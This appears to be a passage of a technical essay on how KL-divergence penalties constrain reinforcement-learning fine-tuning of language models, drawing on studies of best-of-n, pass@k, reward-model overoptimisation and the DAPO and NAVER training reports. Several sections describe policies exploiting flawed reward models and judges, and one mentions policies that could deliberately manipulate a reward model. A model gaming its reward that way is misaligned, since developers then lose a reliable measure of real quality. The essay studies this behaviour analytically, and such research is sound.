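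Suppose a developer always picks tasks on which the current model succeeds 30% of the time. Raising the success rate to 90% then takes at least 0.79 nats of KL divergence for a model of any size, so a stronger starting model has no advantage. If the developer picks tasks that the model solves 1% of the time, the minimum is 3.82 nats, again at any size. By this argument, the minimum should fall as models improve if each is trained to do the same job reliably, such as sorting customer complaints, but should show no particular trend if each new model is trained on tasks it can only just do.

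An average success rate can hide how far a model still has to move. Suppose the reference succeeds 99% of the time on half of a set of tasks and 21% on the other half, for an average of 60%. Nearly all the improvement has to come from the harder half. Raising the overall rate to 90% then takes an average KL divergence of at least 0.40 nats, compared with 0.23 if every task started at 60%. A larger model with a better average may still need to move far on the tasks its developers care about.

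### Real training moves further than it has to

The minimum KL is what an ideal optimiser would achieve. Best-of-n sampling achieves it when an error-free program checks the answers. If several of the n answers are correct, the sampler picks one of them at random, so correct answers keep the same relative proportions as in the reference model. Wrong answers also keep theirs, because the sampler picks at random when every attempt fails. To reach a 90% success rate, a model that starts at 1% needs 230 attempts, one that starts at 30% needs seven, and one that starts at 60% needs three.

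The usual formula for best-of-n, ln n − (n−1)/n, overstates the distance here because right-or-wrong rewards often produce ties. Mroueh proves that the formula is an upper bound in general and exact when rewards are continuous, so that no two answers tie. For 230 attempts starting from a 1% success rate, the formula gives 4.44 nats, while the true distance is 3.83.

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to achieve a similar improvement. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap they found between PPO and best-of-n to how each method searches. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so choosing among 60,000 answers gives a divergence of about 10 nats. Each PPO step, by contrast, starts from the policy produced by the previous step. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps,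 so doubling the length of a run about quadrupled its divergence. PPO also reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n, so some of the extra movement may have been useful.

Whether this undermines the case for a shrinking cost depends on whether the extra movement is proportional to the minimum or fixed. If training always uses ten times the minimum, a strong model still needs about a seventeenth as much KL as a weak one. If training instead adds a fixed amount, say 5 nats of harmless changes in style and format, the strong model moves 5.2 nats and the weak one 8.8, and most of the strong model's advantage is gone. Gao and colleagues found that after the same number of steps, the larger policy had moved less than the smaller one. This is some evidence for the argument, although the larger policy had also improved less.

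Dymetman points to another source of extra distance that could hurt strong models most. A real language model may be unable to represent the filtered model, because that requires keeping the right proportions across a huge number of correct answers. It can much more easily learn to repeat one correct answer. When β is small, any advantage in success rate outweighs closeness to the reference, so training may produce the repetitive policy instead.

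A policy that always writes one particular response y is −ln π_ref(y) nats from the reference, a distance that has little to do with p, the reference's probability of being right. If the reference is right 60% of the time but writes this exact solution once in a million attempts, the repetitive policy is 13.8 nats away, compared with 0.51 for the filtered model. Repetition therefore loses almost all of the benefit of a good starting model.

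Dymetman demonstrates the effect on a toy model that generates three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its last token matches its first, and the reference model gets this right 35% of the time. The trained policy chose the last token based only on the one before it, so it could not copy the first token directly. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences whose tokens are all the same. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. Other policies with the same restriction were much closer to the filtered model, but optimizing the objective did not produce them. Training also collapsed at small β when the restriction was removed, even though the policy could then have matched the filtered model. The toy model has only 27 possible sequences, and Dymetman presents the wider claim as a qualitative prediction, so the size of the effect in large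 language models remains an open question.

### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the starting model?

All of this assumes that the reference gives correct answers with reasonable probability. An answer that it produces once in 256 attempts has a −ln p of 5.5 nats, compared with 20.7 nats for one that it produces once in a billion. If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing answers more common, a policy can in principle get the benefit without moving far from the reference. But if reinforcement learning is valuable mainly for solutions that the reference would almost never produce, a tight constraint could rule them out, and a higher success rate on easier problems would not make up for losing them.

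Researchers study the question with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. This is ordinary accuracy at k = 1, and at large k it approximates the share of problems that the model can solve at all. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared starting models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The mathematics models were Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama at 8 billion. The trained models were more accurate on a single attempt, but their starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. This happened even at the largest size. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

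Yue and colleagues' run on Qwen2.5-7B shows the change over time. They trained the model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those same problems.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

Accuracy rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while the set of solvable problems shrank slightly. By the minimum-KL formula, that rise required at least 0.36 nats on average, and probably more, since the problems varied in difficulty. The filtered model would have scored at least 67% on a single attempt, because it answers correctly whenever the starting model ever can. The trained policy scored about 25 points lower, so at least 25 of the 57 points between it and a perfect score were on problems the starting model could already sometimes solve.

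Other checks gave similar results. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 in repeated attempts. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of them. Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's answers were about as probable under the starting model as that model's own more likely outputs, but they tested only two problems, with 16 answers to each.

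Guessing probably does not explain why the starting models reached correct answers when given hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. For 24 of 25 such problems from a grade-school set, the starting model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. The coding results followed the same pattern, and guessing is very unlikely to pass a full set of software tests.

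The run in the table had no KL penalty, yet the policy stayed within its starting model's repertoire. Yue and colleagues suggest this is because the policy learns only from answers it samples itself, and the space of possible text is so large that samples far from what the model learned in pretraining are usually nonsense and get no reward. In such a run, the main constraint is the model's own sampling, which remains even without the penalty.

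They also tried adding a small penalty, with β = 0.001. Accuracy on a single attempt stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower. One would expect the opposite from a term meant to preserve the reference model's variety, which is a reason not to read too much into the ideal formulas.

Other researchers dispute the general conclusion. Cai and colleagues cite studies in which models improved more when they were judged on their reasoning as well as their final answers, and others in which longer, carefully controlled training expanded the set of problems models could solve. They also tested five starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points, much as Yue and colleagues would predict, while Cai and colleagues' method raised it by 9.8 points.

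However, that method doesn't rely on reinforcement learning alone. In each of three rounds, it takes ten problems that the model barely solves and ten that it fails to solve in 256 attempts, gets worked solutions from a teacher model, and fine-tunes on them before reinforcement learning starts. Yue and colleagues had also found that *distillation*, training on a stronger model's written reasoning, raised pass@k at every k they tested. The 9.8-point gain therefore shows that a model's range can grow, but not that reinforcement learning alone can expand it.

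The evidence for the narrower view comes from models of up to 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change the result. They also think that tasks with many rounds of feedback from an environment might change it, since these could give a model experience that its pretraining lacked. Among the models tested, the larger ones showed no sign of relying less on what they had learned before reinforcement learning.

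Teaching by example also changes what a KL constraint measures. If developers fine-tune a model on a teacher's solutions and then use the fine-tuned model as the reference, it may start reinforcement learning with a 10% success rate on a problem that the original model almost never solved. Reaching 90% from there takes at least 1.76 nats of KL divergence. The larger change happened during fine-tuning, when the KL penalty did not apply.

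## Policy size and the point at which the true reward starts to fall

When the reward has flaws, moving a policy beyond a certain distance from the reference model starts to lower the true reward. If that distance shrinks as policies grow, developers will have to keep large models closer to the reference model, and the regularisation cost could rise even though large models start out better. If the distance depends only on the reward, a larger policy needs no tighter constraint. The experimental results conflict, partly because several experiments enlarge the reward model along with the policy.

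### Two policies and one flawed reward

Gao and colleagues made the first extensive measurements in 2022, on GPT-3 models far weaker than today's. In most experiments their proxies learned from 90,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold reward model, and most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. The gold score, measured from the starting policy's average, followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

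Here α and β_RL are fitted to the data, and β_RL is unrelated to the penalty coefficient β. A larger α makes the score climb faster, and a larger β_RL makes it start falling sooner. The score peaks at d* = exp(α/β_RL − 1). The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so the researchers doubt that it holds very close to the starting policy.

A policy at x times the peak distance d* has a fraction x(1 − ln x) of the largest gain. This fraction doesn't depend on either fitted number, so the same formula applies to every curve of this shape.

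| KL, as a multiple of KL at the peak | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 7.4 | 0% |

A developer who misjudges the best KL by a factor of two in either direction loses less than a tenth of the gain. If the error is a factor of four, staying too close to the reference model loses 15% of the gain and moving too far from it loses 39%, which is a reason to err toward staying close.

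Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and varied the size of the proxy reward model. As the proxy grew, α hardly changed, but β_RL fell steadily. A modest fall in β_RL can move the peak a long way. If α were 2, for example, lowering β_RL from 1 to 0.8 would move the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raise the gain there by about a third. More preference data also helped, although proxies of every size learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

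Gao and colleagues attribute the shape of the curve to two kinds of error in the proxy. The first is simple random noise, which slows the rise in true reward but cannot make it fall. If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, only half of any increase in proxy score is real. The second is the proxy's inaccuracy on unfamiliar text. They think this is the main cause of the fall, and they interpret the decline in β_RL as a sign that larger proxies are less prone to this error.

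Changing the policy's size had much less effect. The researchers trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy gained less, as noted earlier, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, although one might expect a larger policy to find the proxy's flaws sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same for both policies. Repeating the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

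If that gap is an acceptable measure of safety, the two policies were about equally safe at equal KL, so the usual objection to comparing models at equal KL is weak here. If the formula also describes both policies, holding each to a quarter of its peak KL would reduce its possible gain by 15%. The larger policy would lose fewer points because it had less to gain. On this evidence, larger policies lose less reward by staying close to the reference model, but they lose the same share of their possible improvement.

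The paper offers a possible explanation based on Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian account, which treats the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence. A larger reference model might simply be a more accurate model of what human demonstrators write. The evidence would be the same for the larger and smaller policies, so the larger one would not tend to exploit the reward more.

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty separately, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty acted like early stopping. At a given KL, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy score but no higher gold score, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, which slows the growth of KL from the starting model. This indirect limit seemed to produce less over-optimisation than an explicit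 penalty, but the researchers do not know why. Because they varied the penalty at only one policy size, the experiment cannot show whether the penalty becomes more or less useful in larger models.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" lists several limits on these results. It compared only two policy sizes, which could easily miss a trend, and left most of the PPO settings at their defaults. The gold model may share errors with the proxies, and any exploit that fools both would count as an improvement. The paper also suggests that its policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warns that the curves might not hold for models that can.

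### Seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic studied a wider range of sizes in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained seven policies, each roughly four times the size of the one before. To detect over-optimisation without new human judgements, they split their human comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They then trained each policy against a model from one half and scored it independently with a model from the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the independent score was lower.

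One set of runs used the same 52-billion-parameter reward model for all seven policies. The reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, and the lines for different policies were roughly parallel, so increasing the KL divergence from 4 to 9 nats added about as much to a small policy's score as to a large one's.

Bai and colleagues explain the square root by considering a small change to the policy. The starting policy doesn't maximize the reward, so the reward initially rises in proportion to the size of the change. KL divergence is at its minimum at the starting policy, so it rises with the square of that size. Doubling the change therefore doubles the gain in reward and quadruples the KL divergence, as long as the change remains small.

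The parallel lines are weak evidence against the idea that stronger models gain less from each nat because their answers vary less in quality, which predicts flatter lines for larger policies. The evidence is weak because the square-root bound on reward is only an upper limit, and reinforcement learning can fall well short of it. The lines also show scores from a reward model, whereas the smaller gain that Gao and colleagues found for their larger policy was in gold reward, up to the peak.

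In a second set of runs, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored badly on the 52-billion-parameter one. The quality of the reward is a more likely cause than a tendency of small policies to over-optimise sooner, because small policies trained against the large reward model did not show the same problem. Larger reward models were generally more robust.

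Nearly all the human comparisons concerned text written by 52-billion-parameter models, so a small policy's writing was often unlike the text the reward model was trained on. Small policies were also harder to keep stable, and the researchers had to cut some runs short. The independent reward models could have shared weaknesses with the ones used in training.

These runs had almost no penalty. With a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty subtracted only 0.1 from the reward even at 100 nats. On this reward model's scale, scoring 0.1 higher than another response raises the predicted chance of being preferred from 50% to 52.5%. Bai and colleagues suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. Their results therefore show how reward changes with distance, but not how much a strong penalty would have reduced the reward at each policy size.

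### Varying policy size and penalty strength together

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each at seven values of β. They used DPO and its relatives IPO and SLiC, which all learn directly from pairs of answers. The three methods differ in how much the loss falls when an already large margin between the two answers widens further.

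Every model trained for one pass over about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries of 256 other posts with those in the dataset. As β fell and the models moved further from the reference, their win rates rose and then declined. When the constraint was loose, most runs did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse.

At the same values of β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference than the larger models, had low win rates, and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to decline, and with IPO it showed little or no over-optimisation. A developer could loosen the constraint on this model without losing quality.

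This seems to contradict the finding by Gao and colleagues that policy size barely matters, but they used a separate reward model, which DPO and its relatives lack. In these methods, the reward is implicit in the policy, as β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's. Enlarging the policy therefore also enlarges the reward model. The improvement with policy size could have the same cause as the improvement that both earlier studies found with larger reward models.

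Rafailov and colleagues' analysis of answer length supports this interpretation. They measured how well the length of an answer predicted its implicit reward. Length explained much more of the reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger models, so the small model had learned a cruder idea of a good summary. Length also explained more at every model size when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget learns the simplest features first. If so, the little change that a tight constraint allows may go towards length instead of quality.

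The decline may also have a cause that ordinary reinforcement learning lacks. These models learned from a fixed set of answers and never received feedback on their own answers. Suppose the data contain two answers to a prompt, and people are evenly split on which is better. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy gives both the same probability. That probability could be one half, but it could also be one in a million, with nearly all the rest on a third answer that nobody has judged. The data do not rule out such a policy, so moving away from the reference can be risky even if every label is accurate.

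The experiment comes closest to the test needed to answer the question, but it measured only quality. Without separate results for safety, or a ceiling for each model size, we can't calculate how much each model loses at an equal level of safety.

### Larger policies under two kinds of AI judge

In a newer study, Raychev and colleagues trained story-writing policies that produced fresh answers throughout training. They varied policy size using only Qwen3 models and compared two versions of a 4-billion-parameter judge. An *answer-only* judge immediately picks the better of two stories, while a *reasoning* judge writes an analysis first. Both kinds were trained on pairs of human-written stories labelled by the gold evaluator, and the reasoning judges agreed with that evaluator more often on held-out pairs.

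The more accurate judge usually gave worse results in training. With answer-only judges, larger policies earned higher gold ratings. The best checkpoints came late in runs of about 460 steps, at step 420 for the 4-billion-parameter policy and step 450 for the 8-billion-parameter one. With reasoning judges, the larger policies peaked sooner. The table also shows how many Elo points higher the answer-only judge's policy peaked and how often the gold evaluator would be expected to prefer it.

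| Policy size | Gold peak with reasoning judge | Answer-only advantage at peak (95% interval) | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Near the end | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
| 1.7B | Near the end | 113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4B | Around step 320 | 135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 8B | Around step 130 | 302 (158 to 573) | 85% |

After the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked, its rating from the reasoning judge rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. This is the usual form of over-optimisation. The two ratings have separate scales, so only their directions are comparable. The 8-billion-parameter policy's size gave it the highest peak of the four under the reasoning judge, but also less time before the decline.

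Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but do not claim to have shown it. A policy that peaks early in training steps doesn't necessarily peak early in KL. If the largest policy moved further with each step, it could have peaked at the same KL distance from the reference model as the others, as the two policies in the 2022 experiment did. If it moved less per step, as the larger policy did in that experiment, its peak was much closer to the reference model, and it would need a tighter constraint.

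The KL records cannot settle this. Besides the smoothing mentioned earlier, some of the saved values are negative, which a KL divergence cannot be. The researchers also could not fully reconstruct how the values for the policy-size runs were processed, or confirm that each value belonged to the right checkpoint.

The separate sweep over β used an answer-only judge and shorter runs of 260 steps. Gold ratings generally rose as β fell, though β = 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. When gold ratings peaked, the recorded KL was 0.06 nats in the run with the largest β and 0.89 nats in the run with the smallest. Even the loosest run therefore seems to have stayed within about one nat of its reference, so the sweep mostly shows that the tightest settings were too tight. Large policies kept improving under answer-only judges, and the sweep left out the 8-billion-parameter policy with the reasoning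 judge, where stronger regularisation might have helped most.

The gold ratings also need caution because the gold evaluator is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model. It matched the Reddit votes behind its training data 79% of the time. A policy that learns to score well with an answer-only judge from the same family may score well with the evaluator for the same reasons, whether or not the stories are better. The near-identical opening lines in one of the highest-rated sets of stories are some evidence of this problem. When a different and much larger Qwen3 model compared peak outputs from two pairs of runs, it chose those from the runs trained with answer-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. Each configuration also had only one training run, so the intervals in the table don't include variation between runs.

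### How preference data limits the useful distance

Aouad and colleagues ask how far a policy should move from the reference model when its reward comes from M human comparisons. Their bound combines two limits, one of which is the square-root limit on what any policy can gain within K nats of the reference model.

The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the policy has no information about the quality of any other response. Suppose that a share p of all responses is suitable for a given prompt. The policy then has about 2pM suitable responses that it knows anything about, and the most it can do is choose the best of them. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of N responses is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) better than a typical one. Together, the two limits give

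$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the second limit equals 8.7 nats. A larger KL budget raises the maximum gain up to that point but adds nothing beyond it, because the reward contains no information that would improve the choice further. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful budget by only 0.7 nats and the maximum gain by about 4%. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of pM, since a smaller budget wastes some of the data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

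The bound levels off at this point but does not fall. It applies even to a policy that makes perfect use of the comparisons, and such a policy need not get worse. The decline in the training experiments comes from reward models that give confident but wrong scores to unfamiliar text. The formula therefore shows where further movement stops being useful, but how harmful it becomes depends on the errors of the particular reward model.

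The formula also can't give an exact budget. The researchers describe p as a stylised measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, and they do not estimate it. The gain they prove achievable uses a smaller logarithm, ln(p√(2M)), which is only 2.0 nats in the same example. In practice, the formula is useful for showing how slowly the budget should grow.

Their experiments support the slow growth. A reward model with 70 billion parameters provided the gold labels, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, the researchers found the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling could reach with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%,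 so the results for that proxy do not establish the square root. With accurate labels, the evidence for the square root was clearer for the two larger proxies. The pattern also held when the researchers reweighted sampled answers to approximate the optimum of the KL-penalised objective.

All the answers came from one 4-billion-parameter model, and the researchers did not train any policies by reinforcement learning. The result is about the reward data, and applying it to policies of different sizes depends on the theory.

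### When policies improve faster than their rewards

The bound does not include policy size, although a larger model could change σ or p. If a developer switches to a larger policy and keeps the same reward data, the useful KL budget should stay roughly the same, so the larger size alone does not justify a looser constraint. This agrees with the nearly identical peaks that Gao and colleagues found for their two policies.

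The useful budget could even shrink, because comparisons collected from an older model may include few answers like those its successor writes. One can treat this as a fall in p, although that stretches the theory a little. If p drops from 1% to 0.1%, the useful budget in the example above falls from 8.7 to 6.4 nats, and restoring it takes ten times as many comparisons.

Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate at comparing two answers when both had high scores. They give three possible reasons: telling good answers apart may require a more capable model, the training data contain fewer good answers, and two good answers usually differ less than two random ones. A stronger policy produces more of these pairs, so a reward model that was adequate for an earlier policy can be a poor guide for a stronger one.

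In that situation, the regularisation cost can grow even if the safe distance stays the same. Suppose a task would benefit from 20 nats of movement under a perfect reward, but the available comparisons support only 8.7 nats. The gain is at most 6.3σ at 20 nats and 4.2σ at 8.7 nats, so staying within the safe distance gives up as much as 2.1σ. Loosening the constraint would not recover this gain, because the reward cannot be used to tell which of the additional changes are improvements. A developer who sees progress stall might blame the penalty when the limit is the quality of the reward.

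Better judges are one remedy. In experiments by Raychev and colleagues, replacing a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak gold rating of a 4-billion-parameter policy from 1488 to 1719. They also compared two ways of dividing 12 billion parameters between the policy and the judge, using the average rating of each run's five best checkpoints. With answer-only judges, which stayed reliable during training, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge scored 1645, compared with 1513 for the reverse arrangement. With reasoning judges, which did not stay reliable, the arrangement with the larger judge did better, scoring 1488 compared with 1402 for the one with the larger policy.

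Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a given distance d into k such rounds adds β_RL·d·ln k to the final gold score. They note that adding rounds must eventually stop helping. The calculation also assumes that α and β_RL stay the same across rounds, so each new reward model must be as reliable for the improved policy as the first was for the original. That requires evaluators who can still tell which of the stronger policy's answers are better.

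## Longer training and longer answers

When a program can check the answers, the reward stays reliable for longer than a learned reward usually does, so developers can train for more steps and let the model write much longer answers. Both changes tend to move the policy further from its reference model, and the main argument that the regularisation cost grows starts from this tendency. A penalty that hardly mattered in a short run could limit improvement in a long one, even in a model of the same size.

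### How distance grows over a run

In Gao and colleagues' unpenalised runs, KL divergence grew roughly quadratically with the number of steps, as one would expect if the updates pushed the model's parameters in much the same direction. Updates in random directions would have made it grow only linearly.

Suppose the reward gain is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, as Bai and colleagues found in their runs. Write the gain as a√K, and let the divergence after t steps be K = ct². Each step then adds the same amount of reward, but each step also adds more penalty than the one before. The gain minus the penalty, a√K − βK, is largest at

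$$K=\Big(\frac{a}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad t=\frac{a}{2\beta\sqrt{c}}$$

The table uses made-up values: a is 0.1, and the policy reaches 1 nat after 100 steps.

| Steps without a penalty | KL (nats) | Reward gain | Penalty at β = 0.01 | Penalty at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 250 | 6.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 500 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

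At β = 0.01, the best policy is 25 nats from the reference model, a distance an unpenalised run would reach after 500 steps. The penalty would hardly affect a run of 100 steps, but it would halve the possible gain from a run of 1,000. At β = 0.001, the penalty would not stop progress until about step 5,000.

This calculation assumes that more reward always requires more distance, which is doubtful when answers are simply right or wrong. For a fixed reward and a fixed set of prompts, the best policy is the same however long training lasts. A longer run only gets closer to it. Rearranging Dymetman's formula for β gives the success rate q of that best policy, for a reference model that succeeds with probability p:

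$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1}{\beta}$$

At β = 0.1, a task that the reference model solves 1% of the time ends with a 99.6% success rate, but one that it solves once in a million attempts ends with only 2%. At β = 0.001, both end at practically 100%. An ideal optimiser would therefore lose almost no performance to a small penalty, however long it trained. If such a penalty does reduce performance, the likely reason is that real training moves the model much further from the reference than it has to.

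The required distance can still grow if the prompts become harder during the run. *DAPO* (2025), a report by ByteDance and Tsinghua University on an open system for training reasoning models, samples 16 answers to each prompt and discards prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong. As the policy improves, it solves the easier prompts every time, and training concentrates on those it has just begun to solve. The reference may almost never solve these. A prompt that the reference solves once in 10,000 attempts requires a distance of 9.2 nats to solve every time, compared with 1.2 nats for one that the reference solves 30% of the time.

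Other choices of prompts limit this effect. *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), a report by the Korean company NAVER on its reasoning model, describes the same filtering during training and another filter before reinforcement learning began. For the earlier filter, the team sampled several answers to each prompt from the starting model and removed prompts that it always or never solved. Because the starting model could sometimes answer every prompt that remained, the minimum distance stays fairly small.

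*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* compares PPO training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with and without a fixed penalty. It uses two datasets, one of 179,000 general prompts scored by a reward model and one of coding problems scored by compiling and testing the programs. With the penalty, the KL divergence and the reward both levelled off early. Without it, the reward rose at first, then dropped suddenly while the KL divergence jumped.

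A third version replaced the penalty with training on lightly corrected copies of the policy's own answers. Its reward and KL divergence both kept rising, so the model could have learned more than it did in the penalised runs. But the corrected answers also gave the model something extra to learn from, so the difference in reward can't all be attributed to the penalty. On the general prompts, some of the additional reward may also have come from exploiting the reward model.

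### How distance adds up over an answer

As noted earlier, divergence accumulates over the tokens of an answer:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here y_{<t} is the part of the answer written before token t. A limit on the sum and a limit on the per-token average can agree for short answers but differ greatly for long ones.

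| Answer length (tokens) | Total KL at 0.01 nats per token | Average KL per token under a 5-nat limit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 nats | 0.01 nats |
| 2,000 | 20 nats | 0.0025 nats |
| 20,000 | 200 nats | 0.00025 nats |

Most tokens in a chain of reasoning are almost fully predictable from those before them, but a few determine where the argument goes next. Suppose that at one of these points the reference model checks its work 10% of the time, and training raises this to 90%. The change adds 1.76 nats of KL divergence. A limit of 5 nats per answer allows two such changes, whether the answer has 500 tokens or 20,000. A limit of 0.01 nats per token, averaged over the answer, also allows two in the short answer but 113 in the long one.

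A per-answer limit is therefore very restrictive if the model needs a new habit that it will use dozens of times in each answer. If the reference already has the habit in some of its answers, training only has to make those answers more common, and the minimum distance for a given rise in success rate does not depend on answer length. So the cost of staying close to the reference should grow with length if reinforcement learning teaches behaviour that the reference seldom shows, and grow much less if it mostly selects among whole answers that the reference already gives.

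Learning to write longer answers also increases a model's KL divergence from the reference. Suppose the reference has a 10% chance of stopping after each 100-token paragraph, so that its answers average 1,000 tokens. If training cuts that chance to 1%, the average becomes 10,000 tokens. This change alone adds 7.1 nats of KL, even if the model writes every paragraph exactly as the reference would. A penalty on total KL therefore discourages long reasoning, whatever its content.

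Whether the KL penalty limits an answer's total divergence or its divergence per token depends on how the training program averages the terms. The GRPO objective, as presented in *DAPO*, averages both the reward term and the KL penalty over the tokens of each answer. Dividing both by the same length leaves the balance between them unchanged, so the penalty still acts on the total divergence. With a drift of 0.01 nats per token and β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.005 for a 500-token answer and 0.2 for a 20,000-token one. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the penalty offsets a fifth of that reward for the longer answer. If a program averaged only the penalty over tokens, the penalty would be the same for both answers, and long answers could drift much further.

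A coefficient that works for short chat replies may therefore be far too strong for long reasoning. At β = 0.1, the same drift per token would add a penalty of 0.5 points over 500 tokens and 20 points over 20,000, so the policy would have to stay much closer to the reference at each token. A developer who reused the coefficient on a newer model with longer answers would see the penalty hurt that model more, and might mistakenly blame its size rather than the length of its answers.

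### Why developers removed the penalty

*DAPO* trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on mathematics problems with answers of up to 20,480 tokens and no KL penalty. Its rationale is that RLHF aims to align a model without moving it far from its starting point, but a policy learning long reasoning can diverge significantly, so the restriction "is not necessary". This does not establish that the large divergence was useful, though it may have been. The model went from nearly 0% to 50% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. If it had started at 1% on every problem, the minimum KL divergence needed for that improvement would be only 1.6 nats.

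The 50% score also doesn't show how much removing the KL penalty helped. It beat the 47% that DeepSeek had reached with the same base model, in half as many training steps. *DAPO* starts its list of improvements from a plain GRPO run at 30% and adds five changes in turn, covering truncated answers, limits on each update, answer length, the weighting of tokens and the selection of prompts. No entry in the list tests the removal of the KL penalty on its own.

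The system had other safeguards. The team converted every problem's answer into an integer, which made mistakes by the checking program less likely. It deducted more from an answer's score the further the answer ran past 16,384 tokens. It also gave every token equal weight in the loss, after seeing gibberish and repetition in excessively long answers. These measures address some of the degeneration that a KL penalty would discourage. The base model also had no earlier safety training for a penalty to protect. A developer who starts from a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests has more to lose by leaving the penalty out.

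NAVER also removed the penalty from its RLVR stage. Early experiments indicated that the penalty kept the model from exploring varied behaviour, and running the reference model took a lot of extra computation. The report does not compare scores with and without the penalty.

NAVER's later RLHF stage used the same algorithm with a learned reward model and a penalty with β = 0.1. The team calls this penalty relatively strong and says it puts stability ahead of exploration. Both stages trained the same model, so its size can't explain the different choices. The most obvious difference is the reward, which fits the view that a penalty is more useful when the reward is easier to exploit. However, chat replies are also shorter than chains of reasoning, so the same β would restrict them less.

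NAVER found that running RLHF after RLVR slightly weakened the model's reasoning. The penalty may have contributed, because it pulled the policy back toward the checkpoint from before RLVR. The RLHF reward could also have caused the decline, since it scored only the final response and not the reasoning. NAVER fixed this by mixing RLVR and RLHF in each batch, which preserved the gains from both.

Other developers have varied the penalty during training, and not always in the direction the argument about distance suggests. *APO* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems that reason about images as well as text. MM-Eureka trains without a penalty first and adds one in a second stage, while OThink-MR1 gradually strengthens its penalty. If developers were concerned only with giving the policy room to move, they would probably weaken the penalty over time or replace the reference with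 a more recent copy of the policy.

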